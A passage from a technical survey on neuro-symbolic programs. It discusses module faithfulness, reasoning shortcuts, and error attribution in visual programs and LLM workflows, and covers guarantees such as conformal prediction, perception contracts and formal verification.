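A lower error is better, but an error of zero is often impossible. A module that divides its probability equally among three correct phrases has an error of 3 × log 3, or about 3.3. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but not for measuring how close a model is to perfect.

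Subramanian and colleagues then added `extract-answer`, a module that picks the answer directly from the passage. The parser can use it as the entire program when no combination of the other modules fits the question. Answer quality, measured by F1, rose from 60.8 to 63.5, but the faithfulness error worsened from 6.9 to 9.5 overall and from 8.1 to 13.3 for `find`.

The faithfulness scores come from programs that the researchers supplied, with annotated intermediate steps, so the worse scores show more than that a program consisting only of the black-box module `extract-answer` is empty and explains nothing. They show that having the black box available during training damaged the other modules. Whenever the parser chose it, the other modules learned nothing from that question, and the shared text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally. Checking only that a particular program avoids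 the black box would miss this damage.

Leaving out a needed module also does harm. To find the longest touchdown in a match report, `find` should return every touchdown, and a sorting module should select the longest. Without the sorting module, `find` has to select the longest one too. The researchers report an error of 8.4 for a model without sorting and comparison modules, compared with 6.5 for their best model. The comparison is fair only if both models had the same extra training labels, which the paper implies but doesn't state.

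Improving faithfulness didn't always reduce accuracy. When the parser learned from example programs, simple heuristics could supply labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. These labels reduced the faithfulness error from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

### Whether faithful modules generalise better

On DROP, modules that did their own jobs worked better in new combinations. A model trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than", scored 32.3 F1 without module labels and 78.3 with them.

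On images, the researchers tested the models on programs longer than those in training, programs with more filters, and programs that combined two modules never seen together. The most faithful model didn't generalise better in these tests, and the least faithful one, Layer-count, tended to do best.

A likely explanation is that the two designs depend on their intermediate outputs to different degrees. On DROP, an operation such as finding the minimum has to use the numbers from earlier modules, so wrong numbers make the answer wrong. Layer-count can count from the visual features regardless of what `find` and `filter` return. If this is right, good generalisation is poor evidence that modules are faithful, because a model can generalise well by bypassing them.

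Other research on module networks mostly measures accuracy on new combinations, not intermediate outputs. *Systematic Generalization* (2018) trained models on a small subset of the possible pairs of objects and tested them on the rest. Modular networks did well when their modules formed a tree, but much less well when they formed a chain. Models that had to learn the structure often learned a less compositional solution. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, found that the degree of modularity matters a lot, especially in the image encoder. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, point out that the design guarantees a compositional structure but not that each module specialises, and they study theoretically when simple linear modules do.

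### Fixed code above the network

More recent tests mostly examine programs like DeepProbLog's, where all the reasoning follows fixed rules. The rules don't take the image as input, so they can't replace the network's work the way Layer-count did. In these programs, wrong outputs come mainly from ambiguity in the rules and data, or from the network failing to learn the right concepts during training.

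Many of these tests use rsbench, which Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It collects tasks with known shortcuts, including the digit, shape and driving tasks from the theory of shortcuts, and provides software that generates new test images for most of them. The researchers compared DeepProbLog, trained only on answers, with a concept bottleneck model that also had labels for a few concepts. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers or concepts:

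| Task | DeepProbLog, answers | DeepProbLog, concepts | Bottleneck, answers | Bottleneck, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Kandinsky | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| SDD-OIA | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog got most of the sums right while using only about half of the ten digits. The researchers also changed the rules of SDD-OIA, the simulated driving task, to let a vehicle pass red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The score of a model built on CLIP fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, although its concept score was 0.43, slightly below DeepProbLog's. The comparison is rough because the CLIP model's concepts were extracted by a separate method that can add noise, but it again suggests that a model with better concepts doesn't always generalise better.

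A few labels can greatly improve the digit and shape results. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) added prototypes to DeepProbLog, with one labelled example per concept. DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 0.25 to 0.94 on Kandinsky.

Takemura and Inoue instead added more rules and training sums to MNIST-Half, which has two shortcuts that classify 0 and 1 correctly and every other digit wrongly. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the images of digits from 0 to 4 in the standard MNIST test set, so a shortcut should score about 41%. Takemura and Inoue's new method and an existing system, NeurASP, both scored 41.1% on the original task. This suggests that the experiment didn't use the digit-specific rules in their worked example, which leave no shortcut.

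Adding the example 0 + 2 = 2 should determine every digit, since it determines 2, which then determines 3 and 4. One version of NeurASP rose to 97.4%, but a version with more compact rules stayed at 41.1%, and the new method reached only 68.3%. So ruling out shortcuts in theory doesn't guarantee that training finds the intended concepts.

DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in every version of the task. A reasoning shortcut can't explain this, because any network that fitted the first two sums would recognise zeros and ones. The training or the set-up must have failed in some other way, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence about DeepProbLog in general.

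The same paper also tested whether networks could learn to recognise sixes from only the rule about upside-down nines. DeepProbLog classified 87.2% of all digits correctly but none of the sixes. The new method recognised 92.3% of the sixes, and DeepStochLog recognised 97.7%. On a second collection of handwriting, these last two figures fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

### Driving scenes, and whose output to score

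*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) tests a method that penalizes unlikely combinations of concepts during training. On a six-concept version of BDD-OIA, the real driving dataset, every method chose correctly between stopping and going forward about 77% of the time. Concept scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, and Song and Hoehndorf's method scored highest. Removing one term from its training objective lowered its concept score to 0.11 but barely changed its accuracy on the answers.

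A network trained with labels for all six concepts reached only 0.46, and its answers were no more than half a point better. Much of the gap to a perfect score must therefore come from something other than missing labels, perhaps from too little information in the fixed image features the networks used. The score of a network trained on labels is a more realistic ceiling than 1, and it would have been a useful addition to the 2020 test.

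Song and Hoehndorf's digit experiment shows how easily someone who checks only the final digits can credit a network with work the program did. Swapping two digits doesn't change their sum, so a network can report them in the wrong order and still get the sum right. Marconato and colleagues warn that programmers rarely expect this, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means what its author intended. Song and Hoehndorf added a rule about the order in which digits appeared in their data. The network's own concept score was then 0.50, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on digit labels. But when the program combined the network's probabilities with the rule and the predicted sum, the resulting digits scored 0.92.

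### Correct outputs for the wrong reasons

Comparing a module's outputs with annotations also can't establish whether the rest of the program uses those outputs. For example, `find` could mark every dog correctly while Layer-count counted from the visual features instead of from those marks.

To test for this, one can change an intermediate output and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests language models that write out an intermediate structure, such as a marked checklist, before giving a decision. The researchers either correct a mistake in the structure or deliberately alter it, then ask for the decision again. They chose tasks in which a fixed procedure derives the decision from the structure, so they know what the new decision should be. In a module network, one could remove a dog from the output of `find` and check that the count falls by one.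 DeepProbLog's addition rule would pass this kind of test automatically, because the sum depends only on the digit probabilities.

Even a module that passes both tests may rely on the wrong features. If every dog in the annotated photographs wears a collar, a `find` module that detects collars instead of dogs gets a perfect score, and the count still changes correctly when someone edits the module's output. The fault appears only when a photograph shows a dog without a collar or a cat with one.

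## Comparisons and error counts in programs that call pretrained models

Programs that call pretrained models rarely come with labels for their intermediate steps, so most researchers judge them by their final answers. Some trace each wrong answer to the part that caused it, while others remove or replace a part and measure the accuracy again. These methods measure different things and can give very different figures for the same program, so neither is a reliable measure of how much of the prediction comes from the neural part.

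### Three figures for one network

Suppose a program that calls a pretrained network correctly answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about photographs. The network caused eight of the ten errors, and the code caused two. If we replace the network's output with random guesses, the program gets 50 right. The network gets 60 right when it answers the questions by itself.

| | Network | Code |
|---|---|---|
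| Error share: proportion of the failures it caused | 80% | 20% |
| Removal loss: accuracy lost without it | 40 points | 30 points |
| Repair gain: accuracy gained if it made no mistakes | 8 points | 2 points |

A network can have a high error share even when its role is small. If the original braking program used a network only to read the speedometer, and the program's formulas were exact, every wrong prediction would come from a misread speed, even though the code did all the physics calculations. The repair gain measures how much a better network would help, which is useful to an engineer, but it can also be high when the network's role is small.

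The removal loss comes closest to measuring dependence. But the two losses in the table add up to 70 points, while the whole program is only 40 points better than guessing. Much of that improvement needs both parts, so removing either one eliminates it, and adding the two losses counts it twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids the double counting. Each part's share is the average of what it contributes when the parts are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In this example, accuracy is 0.5 with neither part, 0.5 with the code alone, 0.6 with the network alone and 0.9 with both.

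| Order | Code adds | Network adds |
|---|---|---|
| Code first | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Network first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The shares now add up to 0.4, the full gain over guessing. They still depend on what we substitute for a missing part, which here was a random guess. They also measure contributions to accuracy and not readability, so the network's share would be 0.25 whether it returned a value that a reader could check against the photograph or an answer that nobody could check.

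### Failures checked by hand

Most of the error counts come from visual programs. In VisProg, a system by Gupta and Kembhavi, a language model writes a program for each question, as in ViperGPT, but the programs use a small custom language. They locate an object, crop the image around it, run a vision model on a simple question about the crop, and combine the answers with logical operators.

In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues took 100 random examples from each of three datasets and sorted VisProg's failures by hand into incorrect programs, incorrect outputs from vision models, and other causes, such as a correct answer worded differently from the official one. Most failures came from the vision models and very few from the programs. Wan, Kang and colleagues tested both VisProg and ViperGPT in *A Stepwise Distillation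 Learning Strategy for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks* (2023). They also sampled errors and traced most of them to the vision models.

These counts are a good guide to what needs improving. In the 2025 paper, Wan and colleagues trained VisProg's vision models on correct final answers by carrying probabilities through the program, much as DeepProbLog does. On the hand-checked examples, accuracy rose by 6 points on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, by 7 on NLVR2 and by 26 on Open Images. On the full Open Images test with a newer vision model, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 85.1%.

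As with the self-driving program, better final answers don't guarantee correct intermediate ones. One GQA question is whether there is a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program checks each object and joins the results with "or", so a correct "yes" doesn't show which of them is plastic.

The counts also don't measure how much of the reasoning each part does. A program that passed the whole question to a vision model would contain no programming mistake, and every failure would count against the vision model. Few program errors could therefore mean either that the programs reason well or that they do very little of the reasoning.

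A vision model can be less accurate inside a correct program than by itself. InternVL1.5 answered 63.2% of GQA questions correctly by itself but only 56.3% as part of VisProg. CFR, a network trained specifically on GQA, scored 72.1% by itself, 60.3% inside VisProg and 55.9% inside ViperGPT. For at least 6.9% of the questions, InternVL1.5 was right by itself while VisProg was wrong. Someone checking those failures would probably find a wrong answer from the vision model and blame the model, although it could answer the original question by itself. Cropping may have removed part of the image needed to answer correctly.

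The comparison favours the networks used alone, because InternVL1.5 was also trained on GQA. On Open Images the two scores were almost equal, at 41.0% alone and 40.6% inside VisProg. After training on GQA, VisProg scored slightly higher there than the model alone, at 44.7% against 42.7%.

### Whose mistake it is

Some failures could be attributed to either the program or the pretrained model it calls. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen, 2024) rebuilt ViperGPT with different models and tested it on RefCOCO, where the task is to draw a box around the object a description refers to. Of the programs that used ViperGPT's original functions, 12.8% failed to run. One cause was that the detector found nothing, which could count as an error by the detector, for missing the object, or by the program, for not handling an empty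 result. The failure rate fell to 4.8% after the researchers added example programs to the prompt and reran failed programs with a more sensitive detector.

Other programs ran but were wrong. To find the second person from the right, the language model wrote code that sorted the people from left to right and took the second in the list instead of the second from the end. It also confused "before" and "after" in videos. To prevent such mistakes, Stanic and colleagues gave it more abstract functions, including one that returns the part of a video before an event. Accuracy on NExT-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, rose from 11.5% to 57.6%.

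The questions have five options, so random choices would score 20%, and the original programs must often have failed to return a valid option. Some of the gain may not have come from better code, because some of the new functions caption a video or answer a question about it directly, which moves work into the networks. Still, the result suggests that a low rate of program errors is not a general property of visual programs. Wan and colleagues found few such errors in 2025, but their programs were short and written by DeepSeek-V3, a much newer language model.

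### Programs compared with their own networks

Stanic and colleagues also gave the whole task directly to networks that their programs use. They used the object detector for RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, which have similar descriptions, and the vision model PaLI-3 for GQA. For NExT-QA, PaLI-3 captioned one frame per second, and a language model used the captions to choose an answer.

| Task | Networks given the whole task | Program |
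|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 33.5 | 51.2 |
| RefCOCO+ | 31.7 | 45.7 |
| GQA | 40.1 | 33.4 |
| NExT-QA | 58.9 | 61.0 |

The RefCOCO scores measure how much the predicted box overlaps the correct one, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The explicit code helped most with finding objects, where descriptions such as "the second person from the left" require sorting and counting, which code does exactly. On GQA the program again did worse than the network.

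On NExT-QA, a language model given the question and the options but no video chose correctly 53.3% of the time. Random choice would score 20%, so the model achieved about four-fifths of the program's advantage over chance without the video. For many questions like the earlier one about the boy with the sparklers, the program's search through the video may therefore contribute little, even if it looks clear in the trace.

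Published scores can also combine the program's answers with a network's. Stanic and colleagues found that when a program fails on GQA, ViperGPT's public code sends the question to BLIP-2. This fallback makes the system more accurate, but a score that includes BLIP-2's answers overstates the programs' accuracy.

### The same perception with different reasoning

A clearer way to measure the contribution of explicit code is to keep the perception the same and change only what applies the rule. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, made this comparison on three tasks:

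- Addition: add two handwritten numbers.
- XOR: decide whether a row of handwritten zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.
- Shapes: decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

Each task has an explicit rule that stays the same while the images become more crowded. The smallest images contain two three-digit numbers, three binary digits or three objects, and the largest contain seven of each instead of three. The researchers compared five systems, all built around Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text:

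- The model alone gets the image and the rule and gives the answer.
- The fine-tuned model has had further training on answers for the smallest images.
- In Prism, the model lists the digits or shapes, and a language model of similar size applies the rule.
- In ViperGPT, GPT-4o writes one program per task, which calls an object detector and the vision model.
- In VLC, the researchers' own method, the model lists the digits or shapes, and a circuit of logical operations applies the rule exactly.

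These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Size | Model alone | Fine-tuned | Prism | ViperGPT | VLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 27.0 | 79.7 | 50.2 | 19.7 | 54.6 |
| | 5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 46.2 | 1.9 | 57.8 |
| | 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 52.1 |
| XOR | 3 | 71.7 | 99.8 | 51.1 | 85.7 | 97.4 |
| | 5 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 72.8 |
| | 7 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 42.7 | 60.3 |
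| Shapes | 3 | 65.1 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| | 5 | 62.1 | 64.3 | 55.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| | 7 | 66.6 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 92.2 |

Fine-tuning gave the best score on the smallest images of every task, but almost none of the improvement carried over to larger ones. On XOR, the fine-tuned model fell from nearly perfect to chance when the row grew from three digits to five, so it had apparently learned something about three-digit rows rather than the rule itself.

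Prism and VLC read the image with the same model and prompt, so the difference between their scores comes from how they apply the rule. Prism uses a language model, while VLC uses an exact circuit, which raised the score by between 4 points, on the smallest additions, and 46 points, on the shortest rows of binary digits. Chen and colleagues found that the circuit made no mistakes when they gave it the correct digits or shapes, so all of VLC's errors come from the vision model, even on the task where the circuit helped most.

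The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of exact code. Prism's language model was prompted to output only the answer, so it couldn't work through the digits one by one. The model was also small. Larger ones, up to 32 billion parameters, did better on addition and shapes but improved by only two points on five-digit XOR. A current model that could write out its steps might close much of the gap.

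Although GPT-4o wrote a correct program for every task, ViperGPT's accuracy on the smallest images was 96.6% for shapes, 85.7% for XOR and 19.7% for addition. The addition program starts by calling the detector to find every digit, and in the examples that Chen and colleagues show, the detector failed to separate the digits in the two rows. This problem did not occur with single rows of binary digits or with shapes. When the weaker model CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs, those for addition and shapes were wrong, and accuracy on addition fell to almost zero. Nearly all the addition errors then came from the code, whereas with GPT-4o's program they would have been counted as detector errors.

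With InternVL3.5-8B as the vision model instead, VLC was still the most accurate system on all the larger images, scoring 78.7% on seven-digit addition and 87.4% on seven-digit XOR. But the fine-tuned network now scored 95.3% on five shapes and 97.7% on seven, almost the same as VLC. A network trained on answers can therefore sometimes generalise to larger images, although its accuracy on the longer XOR rows was still close to guessing.

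### Right answers from wrong readings

VLC can also answer correctly when its vision model has misread the image. The following table gives the percentage of images in which the vision model read every digit or object correctly, beside the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns give the same figures after Chen and colleagues trained the vision model to name the digits and objects in the smallest images.

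| Task | Size | All read correctly | Answer correct | All read correctly, trained | Answer correct, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| | 5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| | 7 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| XOR | 3 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| | 5 | 64.5 | 72.8 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| | 7 | 48.8 | 60.3 | 74.9 | 83.8 |
| Shapes | 3 | 91.5 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
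| | 5 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| | 7 | 62.4 | 92.2 | 85.8 | 97.4 |

In the addition task, almost any misreading changes the sum, so the share of correct answers matches the share of inputs read without error. In XOR, two misread digits cancel each other out. The gap is largest for seven shapes, where the untrained model read every object correctly in 62.4% of the images but the program answered 92.2% correctly. In about three images out of ten, the program derived the right answer from a wrong list of objects. For example, if two circles have different colours, the answer is "no" even if the model misreads the squares. The program answered more accurately with seven objects than with five, although its readings were worse.

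These errors can mislead a reader in the same way that reasoning shortcuts do, but they are not reasoning shortcuts, because nobody had trained the model on the final answers.

Chen and colleagues also wrote the XOR rule as ordinary Python and got nearly the same accuracy as with the circuit, so the benefit seems to come from applying the rule exactly, whether as a circuit or as code. However, the researchers supplied the rules themselves. In a program hypothesis, the rule is the theory, and someone has to find it.

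When a small language model turned the English descriptions into logical formulas, the valid ones agreed with the true rule on 80% of possible inputs for XOR, 45% for shapes and less than 1% for addition. GPT-4o wrote correct Python for all three tasks, but addition is easier to write as `a + b` than as operations on single bits. These were familiar rules stated in plain English, so the results don't measure how often a language model would find a rule that nobody had described to it.

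### Workflows compared with the model they call

The same comparison is possible for programs that work with text. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote Python workflows by hand for 19 tasks, including financial questions, medical calculations and planning. A workflow runs a fixed series of steps. Some steps are ordinary Python functions, and others are "pseudo-tools", which a language model carries out. The model receives only the inputs passed to the pseudo-tool. The researchers compared each workflow with a single call to the model and with a ReAct agent, in which the model has the same functions but decides after each step what to do next. All the systems used DeepSeek-V3.1.

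These are the scores on some of the tasks, mostly the proportion of correct answers:

| Task | Workflow | ReAct agent | Model alone, default prompt | Model alone, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (company accounts) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Airline baggage fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
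| Penguins in a table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

MedAgentBench requires a system to look up and change patient records through a software interface, which the lone model couldn't reach because it had no tools. Its score of 0.00 is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons, and it lowers the average.

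The workflows' advantage comes mostly from tasks where they had Python tools. On the seven tasks whose workflows included at least one tool, the workflows averaged 0.70, while the model alone averaged 0.33 with its default prompt and 0.45 with a tuned one. On the other 12 tasks, the workflows averaged 0.60, while the model alone averaged 0.55 with the default prompt and 0.62 with the tuned one. Without tools, then, splitting a task into explicit steps did not improve the average score over a tuned prompt.

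The procedure may still have been necessary. According to Kumar and colleagues, much of the improvement from tuning came from instructions that told the model to follow steps like those of a workflow. The explicit steps were now written in English instead of Python. A reader can still see them, but the model isn't guaranteed to follow them, whereas the Python interpreter executes the code as written.

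These figures also don't divide the credit between code and network, because the workflows call the same model they are compared with. The penguins workflow has four pseudo-tools and no Python tools, so the model answers the intermediate questions and the code only passes the results along. Comparing this workflow with the model alone measures how adding the code changes accuracy, which here is by −0.30. A Shapley split would also need the accuracy of the code without a model, which the researchers didn't measure.

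The comparison with the ReAct agent is more informative about control, because the two systems have the same functions and differ in whether fixed code or the model sets the order of the steps. The fixed-code workflow scored 0.08 higher on average and cost less than half as much. On FinQA, the agent scored less than half as high as the workflow and lower than the model alone. Kumar and colleagues report that the agents were often fragile because function calls failed.

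### When the number of calls grows

Breaking a task into more calls creates more chances for a mistake. If a program needs four intermediate answers and each is right 90% of the time, all four will be right only about 66% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. This may partly explain why the penguins workflow did worse than a single call, as may the fact that each pseudo-tool receives only part of the problem.

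The number of calls can also depend on the input. In a 2026 result, a learned program made 41 model calls on one input and 321 on a longer one. A program with a loop can do this without getting any longer, so its text can be a poor guide to how much of its computation is neural. The longer input also produces nearly eight times as many neural outputs to check. If every call had to be right and each was independently right 99% of the time, the program would succeed on about 66% of inputs with 41 calls and 4% with 321. Real programs may do better if later steps catch mistakes or if some calls don't affect the answer.

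### Prompting instead of training

Some researchers argue that foundation models, large models pretrained for general use, make it unnecessary to train neural parts for a particular program. In an approach called neuro-symbolic prompting, a prompt describes what the model should report, and explicit code works out the answer. Stanic and colleagues list several advantages of programs that call pretrained models over neural module networks. The pretrained models need no training for the task, developers can replace one with a better model at any time, and the programs can use an ordinary language such as Python.

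The main advantage for readability is that there is no training on final answers, so such training can't cause reasoning shortcuts or lead one module to do another's work. VLC provides some support for this argument. With either vision model, its prompted version was more accurate than the network fine-tuned on answers on all the larger images.

The same experiments show the limits of prompting. Training the vision model to name digits and objects improved its readings in every row of the earlier table, including for images larger than those it had trained on. On SDD-OIA, the simulated driving task, the prompted model didn't label all 21 concepts correctly in any test image. After training on concept labels, which someone has to provide, it labeled all 21 correctly in 37.3% of the test images.

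A large model doesn't always read digits more accurately than a small one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read all six digits of the smallest addition problems correctly in 54.5% of images, which would be about 90% accuracy per digit if its mistakes were independent. DeepProbLog's program got 97.2% of its sums right, so unless its small network, trained only on sums, had learned a shortcut, the network must have read about 98 or 99% of digits correctly. The small network's task was easier, because it received each digit as a separate image, while Qwen had to find the digits as well as read them.

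## Guarantees and audits for the neural parts

If we know how often each neural part is wrong, we can put an upper limit on how often the whole program is wrong without understanding any of the networks. Suppose a program makes 20 calls to neural parts, each call is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, and the program is right whenever all 20 calls are right. Then the program is wrong on at most 20% of inputs. This follows from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. If the mistakes are also independent, the limit falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2%.

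The 20% limit holds however the mistakes are related. The 18.2% figure is correct only if the mistakes are independent, which is unlikely when all the calls go to one model. If the model gets every call wrong on the same 1% of inputs, such as photographs taken in fog, the program fails on 1% of inputs. The failure rate reaches 20% if each call fails on a different 1%.

Shared mistakes can therefore make a chain of calls more reliable than the independent calculation suggests, but they make cross-checks less effective. Suppose a program asks the same question three times and takes the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. If one model answers all three times and repeats its mistakes, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time.

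The union bound assumes that the 1% holds for the inputs each call receives inside this program, which may be harder than those in a benchmark. An early mistake can also spoil later inputs, as when a detector crops the wrong part of a photograph. But the first mistake in any run happens when all earlier steps are correct, so it is enough to test each call on the inputs that correct earlier steps would give it.

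The limit also grows with the number of calls. For the program in the previous section that made 321 calls, a failure rate of 1% per call gives a limit of 321%, which is useless because it exceeds 100%. Keeping the limit to 20% would require a failure rate of at most 0.06% per call.

Someone has to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that the error rate on one question is below 1%. A program that uses 20 different questions would need about 6,000 checked answers, and the intermediate steps usually have no labels to check against.

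### Sets instead of single answers

Conformal prediction also lets a neural part return a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) compares several ways of combining conformal prediction with symbolic knowledge, by the size of the resulting sets and the computation needed to produce them.

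The simplest form of the method needs labelled images that were not used in training. With 999 images of digits, the method records the probability that the network gave to the correct digit in each, and sets a threshold that at least 950 of those probabilities reach. For a new image, the network returns every digit whose probability reaches the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, those digits will include the correct one at least 95% of the time.

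In 2024, Ramalingam, Park and Bastani proposed passing such sets through a program. In the addition example, the network might return {3, 8} for the first image and {5, 6} for the second. Adding every combination gives {8, 9, 13, 14}. If each set contains the right digit 95% of the time, then by the union bound the set of sums contains the right sum at least 90% of the time. In ViperGPT's program for sharing muffins, a detector could likewise return "seven or eight muffins". The program would then answer "three or four each", and the user would know that the count was uncertain.

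However, the sets can grow too large to be useful. Twenty yes-or-no calls that all return {yes, no} have more than a million combinations, and the program's answer will often be {yes, no} as well. Known rules can help by excluding combinations that break them. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) belongs to this line of work.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If nine in ten photographs are taken by day, the sets could contain the right answer 99% of the time by day and 60% at night and still average 95%. But within these limits, the guarantee is about the true digit, because people labelled the digits used to set the threshold. It bounds the network's error rate but doesn't explain why the network chose those digits.

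### How wrong a vision module may be

A program can tolerate some errors from its neural parts. In 2023, Astorga and colleagues introduced perception contracts, which specify how wrong a vision module can be while the whole system stays safe.

For example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second might estimate the gap to an obstacle from camera images, with a program that brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 40 metres. The car needs 35 metres to stop, according to the formulas in the original braking program. Ignoring the delay between images, it will therefore stop in time if the estimate exceeds the true gap by less than 5 metres. This condition is the contract, and it allows any underestimate because underestimating only makes the car brake early.

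We can derive the contract from the explicit code and the physics without examining the network, and doing so can reveal faults in the code. At 15 metres per second, the car needs about 38.6 metres to stop, so the contract allows an overestimate of only 1.4 metres. At 16 metres per second, it needs 42.3 metres, and the program would be unsafe even with a perfect network.

Engineers must still check whether the network meets the contract. They can compare its estimates with measured distances, but only for a finite number of images. A network that met the contract on 99.9% of images would still break it nearly twice a minute at 30 images per second, though one bad estimate might do no harm if the next one corrected it. The contract limits the network's influence on safety if the network meets it on the road as well as in tests.

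### Proofs about a network and its rules

Formal verification goes further than testing by proving that a property holds for every input in some infinite set. The property has to be written in mathematics, though, and nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, solve this by letting a second network stand in for the definition:

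```
if sign_net(image) == "stop sign":
    driving_net(image) must return "decelerate"
```

Xie and colleagues' software turns both networks and the rule into one logical formula and searches for an image that breaks the rule. If no such image exists, the rule is proved; otherwise, the search can return one as a counterexample. They tested it on networks that recognise German traffic signs and handwritten digits, and report that it verified a variety of properties and produced informative counterexamples.

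The proof covers only what `sign_net` recognises as a stop sign. If neither network recognises signs covered in snow, the rule can be proved even though the car drives past them. To reduce such shared mistakes, Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, work with programs like DeepProbLog's, which turn a network's probabilities into the probability of an answer. They ask how much that answer can change if every pixel may change slightly. In their main example, one network looks for a red light and a car in front, while another chooses between accelerating and braking. The rules require the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a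 car in front. The probability that the networks' outputs obey the rules is

```
P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red_light) × (1 − car_in_front)
```

The software first calculates a range for each network output. Suppose it finds these ranges for one image:

| Output | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| `brake` | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| `accelerate` | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| `red_light` | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| `car_in_front` | 0.7 | 0.9 |

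P is lowest when the first two outputs take their lowest values and the others take their highest, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. This is above 0.5, so the software certifies the image as robust.

The calculation is deliberately conservative. The probabilities of braking and accelerating always add up to 1, so they can't both be at their lowest, and P can't actually fall below 0.612. Because it is conservative, the method never certifies an image if a permitted change could push P below 0.5, but it may fail to certify one that is safe. Finding the exact limits can require checking every combination of highest and lowest outputs, and their number doubles with each additional output.

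The approximation loses little precision when the network is small. Manginas and colleagues certified 90.6% of sums of two handwritten digits and 76.7% of sums of five against pixel changes of up to 0.001. Calculating exact limits for the addition rule raised the five-digit figure only to 78.3%. An exact solver, Marabou, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

For the driving rules, they used frames from real dashcam videos and two larger networks, which were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate:

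| Largest change to any pixel | Test images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

The zero means that the method proved nothing at that size, though the program may well have been robust on many of those images. Even the largest change is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image differ by about 0.004, so none of these certificates would cover a change of one level in a single pixel. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easier to verify would tolerate much larger changes.

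### What a proof about "pedestrian" is worth

The driving certificate also does not catch perception errors. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, the outputs still obey the rules, because the rules are checked only against the networks' outputs, which don't include the red light.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, distinguish two ways a hybrid program can be correct on an input. It is output correct if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if the concepts that the network passes to the explicit code match what is in the input. A program that adds two digits and reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s is output correct when it returns 8, but it isn't symbol correct. If the rules are right, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but the reverse doesn't hold, which is why reasoning shortcuts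 are possible.

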